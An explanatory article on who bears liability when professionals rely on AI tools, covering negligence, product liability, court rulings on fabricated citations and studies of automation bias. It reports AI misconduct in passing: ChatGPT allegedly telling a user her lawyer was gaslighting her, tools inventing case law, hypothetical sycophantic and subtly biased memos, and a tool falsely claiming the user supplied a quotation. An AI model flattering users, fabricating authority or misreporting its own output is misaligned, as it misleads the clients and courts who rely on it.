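# User error or product defect: who answers for harm in AI-assisted professional work

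## The parties, the legal tests and an example to follow

Liability for AI-assisted professional work concerns who pays when a doctor, lawyer or other professional relies on an AI tool and somebody is harmed. Lawyers usually attribute the harm to either user error or a product defect. User error is a professional's failure to choose, use or check the tool with reasonable care, and it leads to a claim against the professional. A product defect is a fault in the tool's making, design or warnings that makes it less safe than the law requires, and it leads to a claim against the company that made the tool. Many harms involve both. Some may involve neither in any form that a court would recognise, and those are the hardest cases.

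Most of the relevant law is older than AI. Very few cases on AI liability have reached the courts, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. In the United States, tort law, which covers harmful wrongs other than breach of contract, comes mainly from state judges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). For England and Wales, the fullest guide is the UKJT Statement, a non-binding legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice backs the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and titled *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers only unintentional harm. The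 European Union has a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

Professionals have always used tools that can fail, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) considers AI awkward because it is autonomous. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), published by SCL, a British technology-law society, lists the features that cause the legal uncertainty: the same kind of input can lead to unpredictable output, the system's reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited control over the output. The taskforce still concluded that English law can largely cope without a special regime for AI.

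### Who can be involved

The person harmed is usually the professional's patient or client, but can also be an outsider, such as the opposing party in a lawsuit. Either way, they have normally had no dealings with the company behind the AI tool and may not know that anyone used one.

The professional picks the tool, types the request, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Lawyers, architects and doctors must exercise reasonable skill and care in their work, and according to Whittaker's account of the UKJT Statement, the same obligation covers their use of AI.

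Most professionals work for an employer or firm, which generally answers for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. English lawyers call this vicarious liability and American lawyers call it respondeat superior. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who carelessly crashes a company car while on company business. An AI tool is not an employee and has no legal personality, so a firm cannot be vicariously liable for the tool itself. For vicarious liability to apply, a member of staff must have acted wrongfully while using it.

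An exception applies to organisations with a non-delegable duty, meaning one they cannot discharge by handing the job to someone else. An NHS trust, the kind of public body that runs English hospitals, owes its patients such a duty. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, a trust cannot escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, although it may seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. A trust could therefore have to pay even if none of its staff was careless.

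The maker is the company that builds the tool and sells it to professionals. Many makers license the underlying model, the general-purpose system that generates the text, from a separate supplier and add their own instructions, document handling and legal or medical databases. The UKJT Statement lists more parties, including data providers and hosting companies, but the distinction between maker and model supplier matters most here. The taskforce thought the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable in negligence, while the developer of a general-purpose model in most circumstances is not, if the harm came from a use that was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

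American product law may be stricter on model suppliers. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, compares them to makers of components, whom US courts have held to the same strict rules as makers of finished goods. On her argument, a model supplier that tries to disclaim responsibility for products built on its model might still have supplied a defective part. Her position does not contradict the taskforce's, because the taskforce was discussing carelessness rather than defects.

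### Two routes to compensation

Someone who has suffered harm, and has no contract to sue on, will usually try negligence or product liability. Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant must prove:

- duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care;
- breach: the defendant did not take the care that the duty required;
- causation: the breach brought about the harm;
- recoverable loss: the harm is of a kind that courts compensate in negligence.

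The Congressional Research Service's standard example of negligence is a driver who looks at a phone and kills someone. Drivers owe other people on the road reasonable care. Professionals must meet the standard of care, which is the level of skill and care that a court expects of a reasonable member of their profession. A court therefore compares a doctor's conduct with that of other doctors.

To establish causation, American law requires that the harm would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them is direct enough. The second requirement typically limits liability to harm the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. A lawyer who files an AI-written memo without reading it has committed a breach on almost any view. But if the memo happens to be right, the breach has not harmed the client, so the client has nothing to sue for.

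Courts readily compensate injury and property damage, but they are warier of pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Clients can still sue their own lawyers over lost money, because the lawyers took on the task of looking after their legal and financial position. It is much harder for someone who was not a client to recover a purely financial loss.

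Product liability requires a different set of facts:

- product: the defendant supplied a product, and did so as a business;
- defect: the product was defective when the defendant supplied it;
- causation: the defect, and not something else, brought about the harm;
- recoverable damage: the harm is of a kind that product liability covers.

Similarly, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

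Carelessness is absent from the list. This is strict liability: the maker of a defective product pays without proof that it was careless. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The bottler may have run an excellent factory, and it makes no difference. Courts justified the rule partly on the ground that a manufacturer is best placed to test its goods and can spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices. They also saw that an injured customer could hardly prove what had gone wrong on an assembly line. (For faults of design or warning, most American courts now apply tests that come closer to negligence.)

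Judges did not extend strict liability to professionals who sell advice, such as physicians, accountants and engineers. These professionals are liable only if they were negligent or meant to do harm. When a lawyer gives bad legal advice, a court therefore looks at how carefully the lawyer worked, but if a machine generated the same advice and counts as a product, the court may look at the machine's safety instead. Whether the machine counts as a product is far from certain, because American, English and EU law treat software differently. Product claims also typically concern physical injury or property damage, rather than harm such as a lost lawsuit.

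The two routes only roughly match the categories of user error and product defect. User error is almost always a negligence matter, but a claimant can also sue a maker in negligence by showing that it designed or tested its tool carelessly.

### Contract and discipline

In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. A client has a contract with the law firm, the firm has one with the maker of the tool, and the maker has one with the model supplier. The client has no contract with the maker or the supplier. Until the early twentieth century, that would have prevented the client from suing either company, because an injured person could sue a manufacturer only if they had a contract with it. The American case MacPherson v. Buick, which concerned a defective car, removed that barrier, and modern product liability grew from there.

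Businesses still mainly use contracts to decide which of them bears the risk of AI errors, and the taskforce expected this to continue. These contracts typically include warranties (promises about how the tool will perform), limits on the amount payable, and indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses). A firm that has to compensate its client may recover the money under an indemnity, or it may have signed away that right, regardless of who was at fault.

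A court or regulator can discipline a professional for bad conduct even if the client lost nothing, and the punishment does not compensate anyone. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) cited an American appeal court's ruling that federal courts have inherent authority to discipline the lawyers who appear before them. The same ruling extended that power to people who practise law without a licence. Nippon Life's case is partly an attempt to bring OpenAI within that group, which could expose the company to discipline even though it has no licence to lose.

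### The release memo

According to the complaint in Nippon Life's lawsuit, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability-insurance claim in January 2024 and signed a release, a contract in which she gave up legal claims in return for a settlement payment. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the claim, and he told her that the release and the dismissal of her case made this impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, holding that second thoughts about a settlement are not a valid reason to reopen a lawsuit. Dozens more filings followed, including one that cited Carr v. Gateway, Inc., a case that does not exist. The volume and page numbers in the citation lead to unrelated employment disputes.

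These are all allegations, and the lawsuit was still pending in October 2026, when Kalish described it in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). Nippon Life sued for interference with its settlement, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. It did not plead negligence or product liability, but the argument has moved towards them. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the complaint should be directed at the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). Nippon Life answered, in a brief that Kalish quotes, that OpenAI is responsible for its tool under traditional product liability doctrine.

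Dela Torre was representing herself, so no professional's care is in question there. Suppose instead that a lawyer is at the keyboard. A client has settled a claim, signed a release and come to regret it. The lawyer, who works for a firm, uploads the release to an AI drafting tool and asks whether the client can undo it. One company makes the tool and another supplies the model inside it. The tool produces a confident, well-organised memo, and the lawyer relies on it. What goes wrong can vary:

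- Version A: the memo says that the client can reopen the settlement, and cites a court case that does not exist.
- Version B: a software fault drops a page of the release as the tool reads the file. The missing page contains the clause that gave up the very claim the client wants to revive, so the memo treats that claim as still open.
- Version C: every citation is real and every quotation is accurate. But the lawyer's request made it plain that the client was hoping for a yes, and the memo leans that way, giving weak arguments more weight than they deserve.
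- Version D: no single memo looks wrong. Across thousands of them, though, the tool's assessments are slightly less favourable to one group of claimants than to others with equally good cases.

In versions A to C, the client pays for a motion that the court rejects. In version D, the harm is instead that some members of the disfavoured group give up claims worth pursuing.

The invented case in version A is a hallucination, content that an AI system makes up and presents as fact. Version B is an ordinary software bug. Version C is an instance of sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want when that preference should not matter. A lawyer may properly ask for the best argument on the client's side, but if the lawyer asks whether that argument will succeed, the client's hopes should not affect the answer. Version D shows subtle bias, a systematic tilt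 in outputs that is visible across many cases but not in any one of them. Sycophancy and subtle bias are both alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its user or maker properly wants from it.

Versions A and B are easy to classify. Version A counts as user error, because a lawyer can look up a citation before relying on it, and courts have already dealt with lawyers who did not. Version B looks like a product defect, because the software failed at the basic task of reading a document. Version C fits neither category well, since a lawyer who checks the memo finds nothing false in it and the software has not broken down in any ordinary sense. Version D is harder still, because a lawyer with one memo has nothing to notice, and only someone who can compare thousands of memos would see the tilt.

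## User error: what a professional must check

Version A of the release memo counts as user error only if the lawyer should have caught the invented case. A mistake alone does not make a professional liable. Surgeons lose patients and lawyers lose motions without doing anything wrong. The claimant must show that the professional fell below the standard of care. For work done with AI, most of the argument is about what that standard requires a professional to check.

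### The standard of care in England and the United States

English courts start from the test in Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* summarises the test as follows: professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. That body need not be a majority. If respectable doctors disagree about a treatment, a doctor on either side is usually not negligent.

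Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority, reported in 1998, added the requirement that the professional opinion withstand logical analysis. This matters for AI because a bad habit can spread through a profession quickly. If many solicitors began to file AI-drafted arguments without looking up the cases, a defendant could find colleagues to testify that everyone does it. A court could still reject the practice, because looking up a case takes minutes and citing a false one can ruin the client's application.

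American courts ask what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done in similar circumstances, though the standard varies somewhat between states. Expert witnesses normally testify on this, but a court can decide without them when the carelessness would be obvious to anyone.

Both countries measure professionals against their colleagues, so the standard changes as the profession's habits change. The profession may not have settled on any habits yet for a new technology.

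### How the UKJT Statement applies the standard to AI

The UKJT Statement is meant to fill that gap for English law. It doesn't bind courts, but judges may well follow it. The taskforce says in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Judges also have little other guidance, because so few AI liability cases have reached the courts.

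The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects a court to hear expert evidence on how a reasonable professional should have done the particular task, and to consider any guidance from regulators. What counts as reasonable care will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", as quoted in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A doctor who asks a chatbot for rare diagnoses to consider may not need to check the answer as closely as one who asks for a dose.

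The taskforce's examples of carelessness fall under four heads:

- unsuitable tools: the professional uses a tool on client work without investigating it or testing whether it suits the task, which is riskier still if the provider is new or untested;
- lack of understanding: the professional cannot explain to a client, even in broad terms, how the tool works;
- loss of confidentiality: a solicitor puts a client's private or privileged information into a system that is not secure;
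- lack of oversight: the professional does not check the output for errors and, in some cases, for biases.

Some of these failures happen before the tool has produced anything. A hospital that buys an untested diagnostic system may be careless even if its doctors read every result carefully. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI*, which predates the final Statement, points out that telling a client about AI does not excuse using it without reasonable care.

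The law firm Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who use chatbots record why they chose the tool, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is not a legal requirement, but without such a record a doctor may struggle to prove years later that they exercised any judgement.

The reference to biases could be demanding, because finding a bias like the one in version D might require a firm to test a tool on many files before buying it.

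### When not using AI is the mistake

A professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI. The taskforce's test is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used it in that context. In the taskforce's examples, listed in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), a radiologist could be negligent for ignoring a system that is highly effective at identifying tumours and available at a reasonable cost. An auditor could be negligent for not using AI to check a huge set of similar transactions for signs of fraud. A solicitor with a case in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes, could be negligent for not suggesting that the client consider AI for a large document review.

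A professional would not be liable merely because a better tool exists. Under Bolam, a radiologist who works without AI has a defence as long as a responsible body of radiologists does the same. Clyde & Co observe that Bolitho makes this defence less secure, because refusing to use an effective system may not withstand logical analysis. They also see some tension with the demand for human oversight, since the system may be more accurate than the clinician meant to oversee it.

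It is hard to say how close any profession is to that point. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But a general survey cannot show that competent lawyers use AI for the task in question, which a claimant would have to prove.

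Lawyers disagree about how their profession should use AI. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the taskforce, described two views in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*. Some lawyers would allow its use only under the tightest regulation. Others expect clients to become unwilling to pay human lawyers for some of their work.

### From Mata to Farris

So far, the user errors that have reached court have mostly been invented citations. The first famous case was Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and sanctioned the lawyers with a $5,000 fine.

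The lawyers in *Mata* had used a general chatbot. *United States v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026 by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court that covers Kentucky, concerned a specialist product from an established legal publisher.

John Farris pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case, then appealed against the trial judge's decision to increase his sentencing level for playing a leading role. His lawyer, Steven Howe, represented him at public expense because Farris could not afford a lawyer.

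Howe told a staff member to upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform in the legal research service Westlaw. CoCounsel produced a first draft of the main brief, and Howe spent six hours adding to it in the same file. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited, though the sources themselves are real. The brief attributed one quotation to the commentary on the federal Sentencing Guidelines and the others to two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, Washington and Anthony. It also misdescribed both decisions. It said the court in Washington had reversed an increase like the one Farris received, but the court had upheld it. In Anthony the court did set an increase aside, but over a point of counting unrelated to Farris's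 appeal.

On 23 February 2026 the court ordered Howe to explain who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how anyone had checked the citations. Howe admitted that the false quotations came from AI and that he had not adequately reviewed the draft. He said he was not familiar with CoCounsel, which his office had acquired the previous August. No one had ever disciplined him in his 40-year career.

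The court appreciated the candour. It responded to Howe's unfamiliarity with the program by saying that the risks of relying on AI are well documented and that lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can contribute to inaccuracies. This applies even to tools from trusted legal technology providers. The judges also criticised Howe for leaving staff to supervise the AI's work, and they gave him no credit for the cases being real.

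They then made several orders:

- Howe would receive no public money for his time on the appeal;
- a new lawyer would replace him and file new briefs;
- the court's chief judge would consider disciplinary proceedings;
- the trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association would receive copies of the opinion.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, was not a party to the case, and nobody asked it to account for the false quotations. The court made no finding on whether CoCounsel was defective. A later article has proposed holding vendors liable in such cases.

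The court cited a study by Magesh and colleagues to show that specialist tools carry known risks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the study found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems, even though these systems retrieve real documents before they generate an answer. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who tracks AI errors in court filings, calls the study outdated, partly because it left out models that were already available when it appeared. His criticism matters less for user error than for a product claim, because an old study is enough to put lawyers on notice that they must check but is poor evidence of how often CoCounsel makes errors now.

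### Ayinde and a firm that ignored the warnings

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two unrelated cases. In the first, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using generative AI to compile them, according to the International Bar Association's article *Technology*. Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke* reports that she admitted they might have come from AI-generated summaries of search results. In the second, a solicitor filed a witness statement with 18 fictional authorities that he had taken, unchecked, from his client's research. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

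Dame Victoria Sharp, the senior judge, held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, whether to advise a client or to address a court. Suitable sources include the government's legislation database and those of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if a trainee had done the work without AI. She also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to make sure everyone complies.

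In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Mullen applied these principles to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The firm had asked for a routine order to transfer a group of insolvency cases from one practitioner to others. The judge questioned whether he had the power to release the outgoing liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor, identified in the judgment as Lawyer A, put the question to an AI tool the firm was piloting.

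The tool generated a rule granting exactly that power, worded like real legislation, and attributed it to a paragraph that in fact deals with who may apply. The output also included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website. Lawyer A did not check it, as far as the evidence shows, and passed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. Neither the associate nor the supervising partner looked up the rule before approving a letter to the court. Lawyer A went back to the tool that afternoon and received several more warnings, the last one nine minutes before sending the letter. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but left the invented text in.

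When the judge replied that he could not find the rule, Lawyer A pasted the real text into the tool, which produced a draft admitting the error. Lawyer A then asked the tool to explain why the first letter had cited the rule. A version of that explanation went to the court, and Mullen found it untrue on the evidence before him.

The judge publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors, though he made no final findings of fact about any of the lawyers. The firm had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The senior associate told the court that she had not known about AI hallucinations at the time, although the firm's AI policy described them.

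This is a very clear case of user error, because the user could see from the tool's own output what to check and where. But the transcript also shows that the tool misstated several provisions in one conversation and, when Lawyer A asked where the quotation had come from, answered that Lawyer A had supplied it. Mullen did not need to consider whether such a tool is defective, because the lawyers had a duty to check either way.

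### How common the cases are

Courts continue to find false citations. In July 2026, an American appeal court sanctioned a lawyer over fake citations in an employment case and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). The court suspected that the lawyer had used AI.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 decisions worldwide in May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Later that month, the barrister Lee's count of suspected and confirmed cases in Britain reached a hundred (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

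These figures do not measure professional error. As Hicks notes, most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. The database also includes only cases that led to a decision, so it misses false citations that nobody noticed.

The trend is also unclear. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that Charlotin found fewer cases in 2026 and attributed the drop to greater awareness and better models. Yet Charlotin's database grew by half in about five months. One possible explanation is that courts often rule long after a lawyer files a document, so decisions could keep accumulating for a while after lawyers have become more careful.

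The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court based in Denver, has made the duty to check a formal requirement. Under a rule posted on 20 November 2026, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. From the start of 2027, the court can strike out a document that violates the rule, disregard the affected argument or dismiss the appeal, and can also impose financial penalties. Version A would violate the rule, but a lawyer could truthfully sign the certificate for version C, because every case in it is real and every quotation is accurate.

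### Sanctions are not damages

In all these rulings, the courts enforced duties owed to the court. A client who wants compensation must instead rely on the lawyer's duty to the client and prove a loss.

The fake cases in Mata probably did not harm the client. He was an airline passenger who said a metal serving cart had hit his knee, and the judge dismissed his claim because he had sued too late. A flawless brief would probably not have saved the claim. If he had sued his lawyers over the invented citations, they could have answered that he would have lost anyway.

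The lawyer's mistake harmed Farris because his appeal had to start again with new briefs. The court awarded him nothing for the delay. The fee Howe lost was public money, and none of it went to Farris.

A court-ordered payment may go to someone other than the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed case-terminating sanctions, which can make a client lose the entire case. Pinsent Masons came closer to compensating its clients. It voluntarily agreed to cover the extra costs its letters had caused them, and no court had to assess the loss.

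None of these rulings decided a malpractice claim. They would help a client prove negligence, though perhaps less than expected. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, breaking a rule can be evidence that a lawyer was negligent, but it does not by itself entitle the client to damages.

The rulings are even weaker evidence on product liability. Farris did not decide whether the vendor was responsible, since no one had made a claim against Thomson Reuters or produced evidence about how CoCounsel works. Howe also had good reason to accept the blame, because courts treat candour as a mitigating factor. A tool can be defective even when the lawyer using it was careless, and a court might then have to divide liability between the lawyer and the vendor.

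### Errors that a check would catch, and one that it would not

Breach is easy to establish in Version A. The lawyer relied on an authority without looking it up, contrary to Ayinde in England and Farris in the Sixth Circuit. A responsible body of lawyers is unlikely to defend that, and if one did, its opinion would fail the Bolitho test. A search for the case would have found nothing, and the lawyer would have had no basis for telling the client the settlement could be reopened.

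The client may still recover little. The client can claim the money lost on the failed motion, including the lawyer's fees and perhaps a payment towards the other side's costs. But the client cannot recover what the old claim might have been worth, because the release would have blocked that claim whatever the lawyer did.

Confirming that a case exists is the minimum. Howe could have found both Washington and Anthony in any legal database. To catch the errors in his brief, he needed to search each decision for the quotation and read enough of it to see what the court had decided. This takes longer, but it is ordinary legal work that a court will expect.

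Now suppose the client's dispute involves 200,000 documents. One is an email in which the other side admits lying to the client to get the release signed, which might be a ground for undoing the release. The firm investigates an AI review tool before buying it and tests it on old files. Lawyers read the documents the tool marks as relevant and a reasonable sample of the rest. The tool marks the email as irrelevant, and the sample does not include it. The lawyer advises that the release is binding, and by the time someone finds the email, it is too late to challenge the settlement.

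A breach is hard to identify here. The lawyer used the kind of tool that the taskforce thinks a solicitor could be negligent for not suggesting. Lawyers use these tools because reading every document is impractical, so a standard of care that required them to read everything would make the tools pointless. If competent firms use samples of that size and can justify them, the claim against the lawyer fails, even if the client's expert argues that the sample was too small.

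Clyde & Co describe the medical equivalent, in which a clinician reasonably relies on a wrong AI output and the patient is harmed. The clinician will argue that they did not breach their duty, and the patient may have to claim against the companies that developed or supplied the tool. The client with the missing email faces the same argument and may likewise have to claim against the tool's developer or supplier.

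Many errors will fall between the invented case and the missing email, where a careful professional could catch the error but might well miss it. Whether missing it is negligent depends partly on how often competent people do so, which researchers have begun to measure in experiments.

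## Reasonable reliance: how well professionals catch errors and how jurors assign blame

Experiments can show how often professionals catch a tool's mistakes, because researchers know which answers are wrong. Most participants so far have been doctors, and the results vary widely with the task and with how the tool presents its answer.

The main obstacle to catching errors is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation that attention is limited, so people attend less closely to a task when a machine seems to be handling it.

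### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the starkest result, from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers simulated the AI, though, and doctors might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often.

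Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians from 21 countries on dermatology. After answering each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, the physicians saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

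When physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's. Still, the result matters for version C of the release memo, in which every citation is real but the conclusion is wrong.

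Other studies report much lower rates of error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells in a sample. Wrong AI advice led them to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) became less accurate after pathologists saw the AI's prediction.

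These low rates are averages over all cases, including the many in which the AI was right and there was no error to catch. In the lung trial, the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. By the paper's count, 12 of these were clear cases of harm from adopting the wrong prediction, or about one in ten. This rate is closer to what a court would want to know, because a claim over bad advice reaches court only when the tool was wrong.

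People also seem to be poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, which suggests that they noticed its effect but couldn't tell whether it had helped.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, provides some reassuring evidence from real clinics. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received an AI-written assessment from those of doctors who had not, so the doctors were apparently not copying the AI. But this result does not show how doctors respond when the assessment is wrong.

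### Explanations, warnings and training

A tool that gives its reasons should be easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model now several generations old: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI.

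The formats differed most when GPT-4 was wrong. When both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted its top suggestion 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for those who saw the reasoning and 30.6% for those who saw a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot errors, but their figures show this advantage only over the list, not over a bare diagnosis.

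*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect.

In a study cited by Chanda and colleagues, flawed AI suggestions reduced participants' accuracy even though they had received AI-literacy training. Warnings work better when they are specific. In a Boston University experiment described in Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its maths. Some said they had always trusted AI with maths, and others mentioned the time limits, which the researchers had set to mimic real deadlines.

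Bad experiences may teach people more than warnings do. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of legal AI in India, surveyed 380 law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. However, the checking was self-reported, and students who check more may simply find more fabrications.

### Lawyers and the cost of checking

The evidence on lawyers is thinner. In one randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students did six legal tasks with a specialist legal tool, a general reasoning model or no AI. Both kinds of AI significantly improved the quality of their work. A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota involved about 100 law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Midwest Frontier AI, a blog, one group used AI from the outset and the other only for final editing. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the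 American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early did better later on, even after the researchers took it away. But Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the participants were students and the tasks were more structured than much real legal work. A court cannot learn from either trial how often a competent practising lawyer would catch a particular error.

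In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of American public defenders, some said misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One said the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis produce text that sounds reasonable but often cites cases that do not support it. The brief in Farris also cited cases that did not support what it said.

A lawyer could ask a second AI system to do the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether five models could find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but it also raised many false alarms and took an average of 15 steps per excerpt. All five models struggled with subtle errors. AI systems and people without access to commercial legal databases are at a further disadvantage.

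According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, users defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. More accurate tools may discourage checking further, because each error takes longer to find. Suppose a tool misdescribes one case in 50 and a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each one. The lawyer will spend more than eight hours checking for every error found. If the tool improves to one error in 500, that rises to 83 hours. A lawyer who stops checking will then be right nearly every time, but a client may lose money when the tool is wrong.

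A high failure rate does not excuse a lawyer who files an invented case without looking it up, but it helps professionals more when they checked and still missed the error. If half of experienced radiologists misread a scan after a wrong AI suggestion, an expert witness can reasonably say that a careful radiologist might do the same. A court could still decide that a common failure shows the need for a second reader.

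### What mock jurors decide

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor acted reasonably. Researchers have tested how jurors might react to AI by giving members of the public short fictional cases (vignettes).

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, analysed answers from 1,356 American adults. In their vignette, a hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. It suggests either the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and her doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment always harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The average ratings were:

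- 5.77 for accepting advice to give the standard dose;
- 5.09 for accepting advice to give the nonstandard dose;
- 4.55 for rejecting the nonstandard advice and giving the standard dose;
- 3.87 for rejecting the standard advice and giving the nonstandard dose.

Participants thought slightly better of a doctor who followed an AI's advice to give five times the usual dose than of one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose. Legal scholars had expected that following unorthodox AI advice would increase a doctor's liability.

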